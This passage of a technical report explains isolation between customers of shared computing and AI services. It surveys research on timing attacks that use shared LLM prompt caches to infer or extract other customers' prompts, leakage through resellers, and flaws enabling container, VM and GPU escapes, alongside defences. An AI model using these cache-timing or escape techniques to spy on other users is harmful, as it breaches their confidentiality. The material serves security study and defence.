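One reason is that observers may see things that the designers left out of their model. Goguen and Meseguer assume that the output function includes everything the system shows its users, and they leave aside whatever users learn by other means. Murray and colleagues give the example of adapting seL4 to a new processor that has extra registers, which are small stores for data inside the processor. If the kernel never reads or clears these registers, one partition can leave data there for the next. The proof might still succeed, because its model of the hardware doesn't include the registers. The seL4 project says that information-flow proofs in general "can never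 be absolute".

Programs can also signal to each other through shared resources that weren't designed for communication. Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, describes how this works with processor caches, which are small, fast memories that hold recently used data. Suppose the hospital's and the insurer's programs take turns on one processor, and neither can access the other's memory. The insurer's program fills the cache with its own data. If the hospital's program then uses a lot of memory, it pushes some of that data out, and the insurer's program runs more slowly on its next turn.

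To prevent this, the system can give each program its own part of the cache. Otherwise it has to reset the cache between turns and start the next program only at a fixed time, because how long the reset takes can depend on what the hospital's program did. Sison reports that the x86 and Arm processors tested had no way to reset many of their internal components. An experimental processor now has the necessary features, but the proof that seL4 can use them to close these channels is unfinished.

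Closing timing channels also slows the system. Steven Lipner found the performance penalty unreasonable in a 1975 paper, according to Purdue University's notes. One remedy is to show each program a virtual clock that advances only with its own activity, but the program's user can still time it with a real clock. Rushby and Randell (1983) favoured physically separate machines, because the mechanisms that imitate separation on one machine are complex and hard to get right. Separate machines remove the shared processor cache, but the two deployments may still share a network or a load balancer.

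Finally, parts that are secure on their own can leak in combination. Suppose the hospital protects a backup by splitting it between two storage companies. It gives one company a string of random bits as long as the file, and gives the other the file with each bit flipped wherever the random string has a 1. Each piece looks like random noise whatever the file contains, so an observer who sees only one has an advantage of zero. Anyone who sees both, such as an insurer with access to both companies' storage, can recover the whole file, even if each company truthfully promised that the data it stores reveals nothing.

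Permitted connections can combine in a similar way. A policy may let the hospital send claims to a clearinghouse, and the clearinghouse send claims to the insurer, but forbid the hospital's other data from ever reaching the insurer. Goguen and Meseguer's definition can express such a policy because it doesn't assume that A may influence C whenever A may influence B and B may influence C. A separation kernel can force all the traffic through the clearinghouse, but someone still has to verify what the clearinghouse passes on. Rushby had complained that nobody knew how to combine proofs about such trusted programs with proofs about the kernel beneath them. The seL4 theorem assumes that partitions cannot communicate through outside devices, so a clearinghouse that both the hospital and the insurer can reach could carry information between them even if the kernel worked perfectly.

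## What can customers of a shared AI service learn about each other?

A KV cache that customers share is a side channel, because the service responds faster to repeated text than to new text. Suppose the hospital pastes a long treatment guideline into a prompt and asks the AI to write an appeal. If the insurer sends the same guideline a few minutes later and can reuse the hospital's cache entries, the service starts answering the insurer sooner.

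This way, the insurer learns only that somebody recently sent this guideline. It receives none of the hospital's text, unlike the customers in Cloudflare's cache incident, who received other customers' text because of a memory-handling bug. But if the insurer sends the guidelines for several disputed treatments, it can find out which refusals somebody is preparing to contest.

The match has to start at the first token, and the insurer has to ask while the entry still exists. According to Sun and Xiao, entries can last from about five minutes to 24 hours, depending on the provider.

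Researchers distinguish between two kinds of attack. In membership inference, the attacker already has a text and wants to know whether someone else has used it. In extraction, the attacker wants text it doesn't have, so it guesses the next word, keeps the guess that gets the faster reply, and repeats. Extraction is much harder because it needs many guesses while the victim's entry is still in the cache, and every guess adds another entry.

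### What makes the difference visible

*CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) compared how long customers wait for the first token of an answer when the cache already holds the start of the prompt (a hit) and when it doesn't (a miss). The difference in waiting time grew with the length of the repeated text and the size of the model, since a hit then saves more computation. It was negligible for a model with half a billion parameters. Faster chips narrowed the difference, and heavy traffic made it disappear, because most of the wait was then spent in the queue.

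They also ran software that detects personal details on three public collections of chats and assistant logs, and it flagged between 19% and 27% of the prompts. A small language model then guessed between 23% and 53% of the hidden details from the surrounding text. This part of the study didn't involve timing, but it suggests that an attacker's list of guesses will often include the right answer, which a timing leak could then identify.

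### From laboratory attacks to commercial services

Song and colleagues showed in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) that an attacker could recover cached prompts piece by piece from response times. Sun and Xiao report that this took about 113 queries per token, using a model trained to propose likely continuations. In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) later ran the attack against undefended servers. The attack had to find the first token of a private detail among 467 candidates. It succeeded 92% of the time with a 14-billion-parameter model but 6% of the time with a 1.8-billion-parameter one, which fits the finding that larger models leak more.

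Wu and colleagues' *I Know What You Asked*, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2025, describes an attack that relies on the order of replies rather than their speed. Some serving software prioritizes requests with the longest cached match, so the reply to a correct guess at another customer's prompt arrives before the replies to the attacker's other requests.

Both attacks ran on servers that the researchers controlled. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025), Gu and colleagues applied statistical tests to response times from commercial services. The audit found caches shared between users on 7 of 17 services, according to *Isonomy* (Sun and Xiao, 2026), a later paper about a defence. Providers then restricted cache reuse to a single account, such as an organisation or a workspace.

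An application can reintroduce the problem with a semantic cache, which stores whole answers and returns them to anyone who asks a similar question. The attacker then doesn't need the exact text, and the time difference is larger because a cached answer skips the model. Yan and Zhang tested such a cache with questions on ten medical topics. An attacker who saw only response times could identify the topic of someone's question in 96% to 99% of trials, compared with 10% by chance.

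### When a reseller merges its customers

Separation by account protects the hospital only if the provider can tell that the hospital is a separate customer. Many organisations reach AI models through a relay, a company that resells access to several providers. The relay checks each customer's key but often forwards all requests under its own key. If the hospital and the insurer use the same relay, the provider sees one account and lets them share a cache. The same can happen if both buy claims software from a company that has a single account with the provider.

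Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *KeyPooling*, tested whether accounts share a cache by sending sets of four requests from two accounts they controlled. In each set, one account, here called the hospital, sent a long random text. The other, the insurer, sent the same text, the hospital repeated it, and the insurer then sent a different one. Providers report how many input tokens came from the cache, so the team did not have to time the replies. With OpenAI's models the four counts were 0, 1,408, 1,408 and 0. The second count shows that the insurer reused the hospital's cache entry. The last shows that the service does not report reuse for every request.

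The team ran five open-source relay programs with two customers behind one provider key. All five let each customer reuse the other's entries, with both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. None assigns each customer a separate provider key by default. Three choose a key separately for each request, so a customer's text gradually spreads across all the relay's accounts.

On OpenRouter, a commercial relay that reports 10 million users, one test account could read the other's entries in five out of five trials when OpenRouter used its own provider keys, and in none of five when each account supplied its own key. Of 28 heavily used models on OpenRouter, 12 showed reuse between accounts, and these carried about a third of the traffic by tokens. One showed no reuse, and the other 15 gave inconclusive results or went untested, so the real share may be higher.

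A relay can't always solve this by opening more accounts. OpenAI separates caches by organisation and creates additional organisations only on request. Anthropic separates them by workspace but allows at most 100 workspaces per organisation. If a relay has more customers than separate caches, some customers have to share a cache.

An attacker using a relay can tell from the count only that some customer behind the same account sent the text, not which one. This anonymity gives a hospital little protection if the relay has only a few health-care customers.

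Sun and colleagues also tried to extract text through a commercial relay. They recovered a sequence of eight words, each chosen from four known options (65,536 possible sequences). This took 258 requests, including checks that the signal came from the victim's text. With 2,048 options for each word, the same method would need about 98,000 requests. They found no commercial service on which they could reliably extract arbitrary text, so membership is the more realistic concern for now.

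### Hiding a hit does not hide the time it saves

Sun and Xiao showed in November 2026 that delaying the reply to a cache hit until it looks like a miss isn't enough to protect customers who share a cache, because the hit still shortens the wait for every request queued behind it.

In each step, serving software takes waiting requests, normally in order of arrival, until it has a fixed number of tokens. It processes them together, releases the results and immediately starts the next step if more work is waiting. When a request hits the cache, the software has less to compute, so it reaches the requests behind that one sooner.

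Every request queued behind a cache hit finishes earlier by the full time the hit saves. On an otherwise idle server, a hit on 1,024 tokens made all 16 requests behind it finish 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier.

The insurer can therefore send its guess together with some short requests that contain only fresh text, and learn from those requests whether the guess was right. This works even if the provider perfectly disguises the reply to the guess.

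Steps can also magnify a small saving. Suppose each bus has exactly 50 seats and people queue in groups of 50. If one extra person joins at the front, the last member of every group must wait for the next bus, so every group is complete one bus later. Similarly, a hit on only 16 tokens made seven of the eight requests behind it finish about 160 milliseconds (one full step) earlier. The guess's own response time revealed almost nothing about this short text. Its advantage (the rate of correct "yes" answers minus the rate of false ones) was 0.07, compared with 0.987 for the requests behind it.

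On a busy server, the attacker sends requests before and after the guess and works out from the replies how many steps passed in between. Other customers' traffic can delay everything without changing that count. The method mainly requires that nobody else's request enters the queue in the fraction of a second when the attacker's requests arrive.

### How well the attack works

Sun and Xiao tested this on a server running vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They simulated the other customers' traffic by replaying a public record of requests to Microsoft's Azure service. With the server at up to half its capacity, a single guess about whether the cache held a text of 256 tokens or more (roughly 200 words) had an advantage of at least 0.98.

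In their first run, the advantage for 256-token texts had been only 0.50 to 0.94. They traced this to a flaw in how they had arranged the requests and corrected it. They decided on the second run's design before collecting its data, then repeated that run with every setting unchanged and got the same result.

Heavy traffic therefore protects customers less than the earlier measurements suggested. When the server ran at a quarter to half of its capacity, the response time of the guess itself gave the attacker an advantage of at most 0.19 for a 1,024-token text, while the requests around it still gave at least 0.98. At three-quarters of capacity, the attack became less reliable, mostly because the server had already deleted the victim's text to make room.

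The results also depended on how many servers there were and how the service chose between them.

| Setting | Length of text (tokens) | Advantage at a quarter of capacity | Advantage at half of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two servers, requests go where their text is cached | 1,024 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Four servers, requests go where their text is cached | 1,024 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Two servers in rotation, one guess | 1,024 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
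| Four servers in rotation, one guess | 1,024 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| 70-billion-parameter model on two GPUs | 4,096 | 0.98 | 0.44 |

When the service sends requests to its servers in rotation, a guess usually reaches a server that has never processed the hospital's text. This weakens the attack, but it also makes the cache less useful, because legitimate requests miss the stored text just as often. An attacker who sends one guess to each of four servers regains an advantage of 0.34 to 0.41 for texts of this length.

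One experiment resembled the hospital's situation. A victim asked questions about a collection of 48 Wikipedia articles, and ordinary retrieval software added relevant passages to each prompt. The attacker had to identify which of four passages the software had put first. The attacker was right in 85% to 97% of cases, depending on the load, compared with 25% by chance. But the attacker knew when the victim was asking, which the insurer usually wouldn't.

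An attacker that is accurate on single guesses can still get mostly false alarms when it tests many texts. The attacker wrongly answered "yes" in 1 of 782 trials at up to half of capacity, which is consistent with a true error rate of up to 0.61%. Suppose the insurer tests 1,000 texts and the hospital has used only one of them. At an error rate of 0.61%, the insurer would get about six false alarms along with the one correct "yes". The insurer learns most when it already has a short list of likely texts.

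The attack infers only membership, and Sun and Xiao did not test it on any deployed service. Short texts are also harder to detect on commercial services that process more tokens per step.

### Why random delays do not help much

The provider could add a random delay to every reply. One proposed defence, KVGov, adds noise with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds. When Sun and Xiao added that noise to their recordings, the attacker's advantage stayed above 0.98 at loads up to half of capacity.

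The time saved is the same for every reply while the noise varies, so the attacker can reduce the noise by averaging. Averaging 16 replies cuts its standard deviation to a quarter. To bring the attacker's advantage down to 0.1 on an idle server, the average delay had to be about 9 to 16 times the shift, the time by which the hit moves later requests forward. This added an average of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds to each reply, in most cases far more than the cache saves.

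Looking for suspicious bursts of requests is also unreliable. A customer that sorts long documents in batches, with a one-word answer for each, produces much the same pattern, so a provider that blocks the pattern also blocks that customer.

### What customers can gain without leaking

These failures have a common cause. If the hospital benefits from text other customers sent, it must notice some effect, such as a faster reply or a lower bill, from which it learns something about those customers. Sun and Xiao turned this into a theorem about ε, the largest advantage the service allows any observer.

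Suppose k other accounts have sent a certain text, and the hospital's requests are faster as a result. By the definition of ε, replacing the text in one of those accounts with random text of the same length changes the distribution of what the hospital sees by at most ε. Each further replacement changes it by at most ε again. After k replacements, no other account has sent the text, so the hospital's requests are no longer faster because of others, and the total change in the distribution is at most kε.

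If the benefit is measured over a range of length R, the hospital's average gain is at most R × k × ε. For example, if we count waiting times up to 10 seconds, five other accounts have sent the text, and ε is 0.001, the hospital can save at most 10 × 5 × 0.001 = 0.05 seconds on average. Without protection, a hit on 4,096 tokens saved about 0.3 seconds in their tests. If ε is zero, the hospital gains nothing under any system design.

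The theorem has several premises:

- The observer stays within the provider's rate limits.
- The attacker does not use the victim's account.
- The length of the victim's answers is fixed in advance. The victim's later requests can depend on when answers arrive and how long they are, but not on what they contain.
- The time a step takes depends on how much text it processes, not on what the text says. This is roughly true of dense models, which use all their weights for every token. It is not true of mixture-of-experts models, which use different parts of the network for different tokens.

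The condition on content is unrealistic for the hospital, since a clerk who reads a draft and asks for a correction is reacting to its content. In such cases the victim's own behaviour can reveal something, even if customers share no cache. The last premise excludes many current models, including some from DeepSeek and Qwen. The attack doesn't depend on that premise, and it reached an advantage of 0.95 to 1.00 on a DeepSeek mixture-of-experts model.

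The provider can still save computation when ε is zero by simulating what the server would have done without any hits between customers and releasing every reply at the simulated time. Sun and Xiao prove that this works for a single server under strict conditions, such as exact release times. However, the provider knows only roughly how long the skipped work would have taken, so it has to allow for the longest plausible time in every step that might contain a hit. Sun and Xiao estimate that the resulting pauses would use up the saving from one 1,024-token hit within 0.4 to 50 seconds.

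### How much a small leak lets an attacker guess

A provider that accepts a small leak needs to know what the leak could expose. The guessing bound from earlier, m + (1 − m)T, gives a limit once the provider knows T, the largest difference between the attacker's views under any two candidates. Sun and Xiao show that T is at most 2dε if the candidates have the same length and differ in at most d segments, at the same positions.

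The factor of 2 comes from comparing candidates by way of random text. To change one candidate into another, we replace each differing segment with random tokens, then replace those tokens with the other candidate's text. Each replacement changes the attacker's view by at most ε, and there are d segments.

Suppose the hospital's appeals follow a standard form in which only the treatment varies, and the insurer considers 1,000 treatments equally likely. Then m, the probability of the most likely candidate, is 0.001, and d = 1. With ε = 0.05, T = 2 × 1 × 0.05 = 0.1, and the chance of a correct guess is at most 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.1, or about 10%.

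The insurer would still be wrong at least nine times out of ten, but its chance of guessing correctly could be a hundred times what it was before. To keep that chance below 1%, the provider would need an ε of about 0.0045. If the form varied in five places, the limit at ε = 0.05 would rise to about 50%. At the 0.98 that the attack achieved on an undefended server, the formula gives no limit. The formula applies only if the service uses the text solely to look up cache entries, so it doesn't cover semantic caches or content filters.

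### Comparing the defences

The simplest defence is to give each customer a cache salt, a secret value that the software mixes into the key of the first block of text. Every later key depends on the one before it, so the keys of two customers with different salts never match, even if they send identical prompts. Under Sun and Xiao's conditions on the victim, this defence leaks nothing about the text.

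Separating caches by account slows a service more when its customers have more text in common. In the Isonomy tests, Sun and Xiao found that separation kept 94.5% of the throughput of full sharing when customers mostly repeated their own text, but only 80% when they shared many documents. Yan and Zhang sent short public prompts to a 14-billion-parameter model and measured waits 44% to 46% longer with separate caches.

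Full separation costs more for AI agents, because their prompts often begin with thousands of tokens of public instructions. Sun and colleagues estimated that it would multiply the input cost of such prompts by 2.3 to 3.1. If customers shared only the public instructions, with the salt applied from the first private word onward, the cost would rise by 1.7% to 2.5%. An attacker could then still find out that someone had used a particular agent, but not what they asked it.

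Salts protect only the groups that someone has defined. A provider can't give the hospital and the insurer different salts if a relay presents them as one customer, so the relay has to identify the customer behind each request. In a test with OpenAI's models, Sun and colleagues had one relay program attach a value derived from each customer's identity. Reuse between customers fell from all three trials to none, and each customer could still reuse its own text. However, OpenAI offers the field that carried this value for directing traffic and doesn't promise that it will keep customers apart.

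**Selective sharing.** Other systems try to separate only sensitive text. SafeKV keeps new entries private until a detector classifies them as harmless. Sun and Xiao did not run SafeKV, but they point out that an attacker can still check whether the cache holds any text the detector clears. In the hospital's case, a published treatment guideline would probably count as harmless, but someone's use of it may be sensitive.

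CacheSolidarity lets customers share a cache entry until a second customer reuses it, then marks the entry and restricts further reuse. Pennas and colleagues report up to 70% more cache reuse and 30% lower latency than with separate caches. Sun and Xiao ran the published code and detected the first reuse with an advantage of about 0.98. The marks also leak information, with an advantage of 0.97 to 0.98, because they change how much of a later request hits the cache.

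CacheSolidarity also has a component that turns protection off when cache hits and misses are hard to tell apart, for example under heavy traffic. The published code didn't include this component, so Sun and Xiao kept protection on throughout. If the component relies only on a request's own response time, it could turn protection off while requests queued behind a hit still reveal that hit.

Mirage, a system by Yan and Zhang, leaves the cache shared and detects guessing. An attacker extracting a secret has to try many continuations of the same opening text, which a doctor with a question about one patient doesn't need to do. Mirage lets the first continuation through at normal speed. If the same user quickly tries a second one, it delays the replies so that cache hits look like misses. In Yan and Zhang's tests, this cut the success of three earlier attacks to 0.4% or less and slowed ordinary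 public prompts by no more than 1.5%.

Yan and Zhang argue that one free guess is harmless because a secret has many possible values. That is reasonable for extracting a secret, but an insurer that already has the guideline needs only one guess to find out whether someone has used it. Mirage also lets the server run at full speed and delays only the suspicious replies, so requests queued behind a hit should still finish early. In the Isonomy paper, Sun and Xiao examine Mirage's design but do not run this attack on it. They find that its delays can hide a hit's own timing on a single server but not across several. A hit may go to the server that holds the text and a miss to another with a different queue, so a delay based on the first server's queue doesn't reliably match the timing of a miss.

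**Isonomy**, Sun and Xiao's own defence, treats every request as separate by default, even within one account. It lets requests use the whole cache but delays each reply until about when it would have been ready without other people's cached text. In prediction mode, it calculates that time and adds a random element. In execution mode, it reserves a place in the queue for the work the cache let it skip, and fills that place with other requests where it can.

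Prediction mode kept about 98% of the throughput of full sharing, more than separation by account did. It delayed hits by about a third of a second on average. Execution mode needed more computing power and did worse than separation by account. In both modes, the attacker's estimated advantage was at most 0.07, compared with up to 0.98 without protection. If 0.07 were the true ε for everything the insurer could see, the insurer's chance of guessing the treatment in the earlier example could still reach about 14%.

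| Defence | Text that customers can reuse | Result against the attack through later requests |
|---|---|---|
| Cache salt for each customer | Their own | Nothing to read, if each customer really has its own salt |
| SafeKV | Their own, and whatever a detector clears | Analysed but not run; cleared text stays readable |
| CacheSolidarity | Everyone's, until a second customer reuses it | Tested; advantage of 0.97 to 0.98 |
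| Mirage | Everyone's | Not tested |
| Isonomy | Everyone's, with delayed replies | Outside its scope; it assumes that customers cannot see each other's load |

Isonomy is meant for services where customers can't see each other's load. That is a large assumption, since the attack through later requests depends on customers being able to see it. The same research group produced the attack, the relay study and Isonomy, so an outside test of the defence would be valuable.

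A separate salt is the safest of these options for a hospital that mainly wants confidentiality, because it doesn't depend on a detector, a prediction or a guess about how attackers behave. The hospital can still reuse its own text.

### Can customers see each other's load on the large services?

To test whether Isonomy's assumption holds in practice, Sun and Xiao used one model each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In each trial, one request carried either a very long new prompt or a very short one, and they tried to detect which by sending other short requests around it. A long prompt adds more work than a cache hit saves, so a hit should be even harder to detect than a long prompt.

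The long prompt clearly delayed its own reply, with an advantage of between 0.79 and 0.997. Any effect on the other requests was within measurement noise. For requests sent just after the long prompt, the estimated advantage was close to zero, with 95% upper confidence limits between 0.019 and 0.037. This suggests that the attack through later requests would not currently work on these services, perhaps because they spread customers over many machines.

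A salt hides what the hospital writes but not how much work it sends, so the insurer might learn from slower replies that the hospital is preparing a large batch of appeals. But on the three services, even a very long prompt had no visible effect on other requests, although the researchers did not test a surge of thousands of requests.

Smaller installations may be different. A health group whose hospitals and insurance arm share its own two servers is much closer to the laboratory set-up than to a global service. Its staff could run the same test, which needs only ordinary requests and works before anyone turns on cache sharing.

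## Which techniques separate deployments, and what does each one remove?

A cache salt works inside one copy of the serving software, so it doesn't help if that software has a serious bug or somebody takes over the machine. Providers can also give the hospital and the insurer separate operating systems, chips, servers or buildings. Most of these forms of separation can be ranked by how much the two customers still share. Encryption and trusted execution environments fit the ranking less well, because they mainly protect the hospital from the provider.

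### Containers

A container is a group of programs that the operating system keeps apart from everything else on a machine. The kernel, the core of the operating system, gives the hospital's container its own files, network connections and share of memory, and hides the insurer's from it. Containers cost very little because they start within seconds and use almost no extra capacity.

However, all the containers on a machine share its kernel, so one kernel flaw can expose them all. Researchers disclosed such a flaw, Copy Fail, in April 2026. University of Toronto's *"Copy Fail" Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026) traces it to a Linux version from 2017 and notes that AI-assisted analysis helped find it. The flaw could let an ordinary user become the machine's administrator, and a program in one container could use it to take over the host machine and reach other tenants. By 30 April,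 UCLA (2026) was passing on reports of real attacks.

AI services also share the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which lets containers use GPUs. *NVIDIAScape*, by the cloud security company Wiz, describes a 2025 flaw in the toolkit that gave a malicious container full control of the host. Wiz had found a similar flaw the year before, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) lists another serious one from July 2026. According to SC Media, Wiz concluded that services should not rely on containers alone and need at least one stronger barrier, such as virtual machines.

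### Virtual machines

With virtual machines, the hospital and the insurer each run a complete operating system with its own kernel. A hypervisor divides the physical machine between them. An attacker who controls the insurer's kernel still has to find a flaw in the hypervisor, which is usually a much smaller target. The drawback is that each customer's operating system takes up some memory.

The hypervisor is then the part that everyone must trust, and many providers use the same one. Wilhelm (2021), of Google's Project Zero, wrote that almost all large cloud companies except Microsoft's Azure ran on KVM, which is part of Linux. In July 2026, a KVM flaw called Januscape came to light after 16 years. It affected both AMD and Intel processors, and Google paid $250,000 for the discovery, according to Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026).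 The attacker needs administrator rights inside a virtual machine, which cloud customers normally have in their own. The attacker could then take over the physical machine and, according to SC Media's *Linux bug dormant for 16 years can cause a VM escape*, the other virtual machines on it. UW–Madison's *Linux KVM Hypervisor Escape Vulnerability* (2026) reported no known real attacks, although a working demonstration was public.

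Amazon's proof for its Nitro component addresses this kind of flaw. But even a perfect hypervisor leaves timing channels between virtual machines on the same processor, and the host's administrator can normally read the virtual machines' memory.

### Dividing a GPU

Many jobs need only part of a GPU. Red Hat's *MIG (Multi-Instance GPU)* gives the example of a training job that might use 20% of the GPU's memory. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature (MIG) therefore splits one chip into up to seven partitions, each with its own processing units and memory. NVIDIA states in its user guide that each partition has a separate path through the whole memory system, and that one client "cannot impact the work or scheduling of other clients". The main drawback is that the insurer can't use the hospital's partition when it is idle.

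NVIDIA promises something close to noninterference, but at least one of its products doesn't provide it. In *PAGE404*, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) studied the GH200, which joins a processor and a GPU so that the GPU can work directly on the processor's memory. Hardware counters record which regions of that memory the GPU uses most, and driver software moves the data in those regions closer to the GPU. All the partitions share one pool of counters and one driver, so one tenant's activity affects when another tenant's data is moved.

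Two cooperating programs in different partitions could pass about 8,500 bits a second this way, with a 1.5% error rate. Under the same ideal assumptions as before, a 256-bit key would cross in about 0.03 seconds and a page of text in about two seconds. Without cooperation, a spy could identify the language model its neighbour was running with roughly 90% accuracy. It could also estimate the length of the text the model was processing to within about five tokens on average.

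NVIDIA replied that it doesn't consider this a security issue, because the leak is coarse and untrusted tenants don't share NVLink, the connection between its chips. Nazaraliyev and colleagues answer that the attack doesn't need a shared NVLink. "Coarse" fairly describes the leak of prompt lengths, but it hardly describes a covert channel that carries a page in two seconds. The result concerns the GH200's memory design, so it doesn't show that every partitioned GPU leaks in the same way.

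Memory faults are a more serious problem. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) reports on two attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, which corrupt a graphics card's memory. In a demonstration on a consumer card, GeForge gave the attacker full control of the host machine. The researchers said both attacks could do the same on a professional card.

### Separate GPUs in one server

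The provider could instead give each customer whole GPUs, but GPUs in the same server still share its main memory. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) showed in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* that a program on one GPU can detect another customer's work by timing its own reads from main memory. The reads slow down when the other customer's GPU writes to many different parts of that memory.

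The attack needs no special privileges, no requests to the neighbour's service and no direct link between the GPUs. The researchers ranked a neighbouring model's answers by length almost perfectly (rank correlation 0.99). They could also tell whether the model had refused a request, with up to 95.5% accuracy, if its refusals were shorter than its other answers. Two cooperating programs could exchange 20 bits a second, enough to pass a 256-bit key in about 13 seconds.

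The attack works only if the neighbour's model writes to main memory continuously, as some models do when they don't fit on the GPU. A standard vLLM installation that wrote only in bursts did not leak measurably. Even against models that do write continuously, the complete attack worked in only about two thirds of cases, because the attacker often couldn't tell where one answer ended and the next began.

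The remedy is fairly easy because large servers often have two processors, each with its own memory controller. When the researchers put the two customers on different controllers, the neighbour's effect on each read fell from hundreds of nanoseconds to less than one.

### Dividing the network

Servers also exchange data with storage and with each other. On an ordinary network, the provider can create virtual local area networks (VLANs). A switch labels each message with a network number and delivers it only to ports on that network. The hospital's servers might be on network 10 and the insurer's on network 20.

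Clusters of GPU servers often use a faster type of network called InfiniBand, which uses partition keys instead. Every port has a list of the keys it may use, every message carries a key, and the receiving port discards messages whose key isn't on its list. Each port is also a full or a limited member of its partition, and two limited members can't communicate. A provider could make a storage server a full member and the hospital and the insurer limited members, so that both customers could reach the storage but not each other.

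These methods require little beyond setup, but the customer has to trust the switches and whoever configures them. On InfiniBand, a central program called the subnet manager assigns the keys, so anyone who controls it can move the insurer into the hospital's partition. A single wrong entry can do the same by accident. Neither method encrypts anything. Neither reserves capacity by itself, so a burst of traffic from the insurer can still slow the hospital down.

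### Dedicated machines

On a bare-metal dedicated machine, the hospital's software runs directly on a server that no other customer uses. This removes the shared kernel, hypervisor, processor cache, memory and GPUs, along with every timing channel that depends on them, but the network, storage and login system are still shared.

The provider also keeps remote access to the server, usually through a small built-in management computer that lets staff restart the machine or reinstall its software even when the main system is off. If the insurer rented the same server last month, it might have left something behind, so the hospital depends on the provider to have erased the disks and checked the firmware, the built-in software that starts the machine. These risks are easier to manage than those from a neighbour on the same chip, but the hospital pays for a whole server.

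### A separate encryption key for each customer

Providers can encrypt each customer's stored data under a different key. Typically, the storage software encrypts each file with a separate data key, then encrypts that data key with a master key that belongs to the customer. To open the file, the software must have a key service decrypt the data key. The service checks the requester's identity and records the request, and the customer can withdraw permission at any time.

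Unlike one shared encryption key, separate keys also help if faulty software hands the insurer the hospital's file, as long as the insurer's account has no right to use the hospital's key. Separate keys usually add a modest fee and the risk of losing a key.

But the model has to work on readable text, so an administrator with enough access can still read the prompt, the KV cache and the answer in memory. The hospital also has to trust the key service, which often belongs to the same cloud company that stores the files.

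### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment (TEE) protects data while a program is using it. On current servers it usually encloses a whole virtual machine, as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP do. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's data before writing it to memory and decrypts it when reading it back, using a key that the hypervisor never has. An administrator who tries to read the hospital's prompts from memory sees only encrypted data.

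The hospital also needs evidence that such an environment exists and that the right software is running in it. This is the purpose of attestation, which typically works as follows:

1. When the virtual machine starts, the processor calculates a fingerprint of the software it loads. Changing the software changes the fingerprint.
2. The hospital's computer sends the machine a random number, so that nobody can answer with an old report.
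3. The machine returns a report that contains the fingerprint, the random number, the version of the processor's security software and an encryption key created inside the protected environment. It signs the report with an attestation key that depends on a secret built into the hardware.
4. The hospital's computer checks the signature. A chain of certificates leads from the attestation key back to Intel or AMD.
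5. It compares the fingerprint with that of the software it expects, and rejects machines with outdated or revoked security software.
6. If every check succeeds, it encrypts the prompt so that only the software inside the protected environment can read it.

A matching fingerprint shows which program is running, but not whether that program is safe. If the approved software writes prompts to a log, its fingerprint will still match. Someone therefore has to inspect the software and publish the expected fingerprint.

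### Confidential GPUs

An AI service needs more than encrypted processor memory, because most of its work happens on GPUs. NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs can join the protected environment. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) explains that the system then encrypts the data and commands passing between processor and GPU, as well as traffic between GPUs. The GPU produces its own attestation report and releases the session keys only after the checks succeed.

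In tests of the same workloads on one eight-GPU server, turning the protection on made running a model about 1% to 3% slower with well-configured software, but 30% to 40% slower with some standard set-ups. This was mainly because the processor took about 12 microseconds longer to send each instruction to the GPU. In one test, each step of an answer required 181 separate instructions and took 2.41 times as long with protection. When the software bundled the whole step into one package, it took 1.04 times as long. Training was 10% to 13% slower, because the GPUs exchange far more data during training.

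Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing company, but they note that NVIDIA independently reports similarly low overhead for well-configured systems. They measured only speed and assumed that the protection works. Checking the protection is harder because much of NVIDIA's system is proprietary and undocumented. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) had to reconstruct how the system works in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*.

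A TEE, like an ordinary virtual machine, doesn't separate customers who share it, so a bug like the one in Cloudflare's cache would expose the same text there.

### Two services and the evidence they offer

Apple's Private Cloud Compute runs AI requests that are too demanding for a user's phone or computer. In *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises that the servers use personal data only to answer the request and keep none of it afterwards, and that even Apple's staff can't see the data during processing. To support this, Apple left out the tools administrators normally use to log in to a running server and inspect it, according to a passage quoted by Gruber (2024).

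Apple also publishes the software images for every version it deploys, so outside researchers can examine them. A user's device sends data only to servers that can prove they are running publicly listed software. Simon Willison's Weblog (2024) calls this the most impressive part, because it addresses the risk that a later software change quietly breaks the promise. The security firm Trail of Bits thought the design far better than many others, but its *PCC* (2024) points out that the servers can avoid keeping any trace of the data only because they run models and don't train them.

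At first the service ran only on Apple's chips in Apple's data centres. In June 2026, Apple announced that the service would also run on Google Cloud, with Intel processors that support TDX, NVIDIA's confidential GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says the same requirements apply, including that outsiders can verify the software and that no administrator has special access to running servers. Google now operates some of the machines, while Apple keeps "complete control" of the software, according to Fierce Network's *Apple tries to prove trust is portable with Google Cloud private AI*.

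Customers of Amazon's Bedrock, which offers models from several companies, have to rely more on the operator's assurances. AWS's *How public safety agencies can meet AI data security requirements* tells police and emergency services that the companies behind the models never receive their prompts or the models' answers. It describes private network connections, encrypted storage and a hardware platform, Nitro, that the security firm NCC Group has examined. AWS's contract terms also forbid using customers' data for training.

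These are substantial protections, but the post describes no check that an agency's own software could make before sending a prompt, so the agency would have to rely on AWS, its contract and the outside review. By contrast, an Apple device can refuse to send anything to a server that fails attestation, although its owner still relies on Apple to have programmed the device honestly.

### Attacks on trusted execution environments

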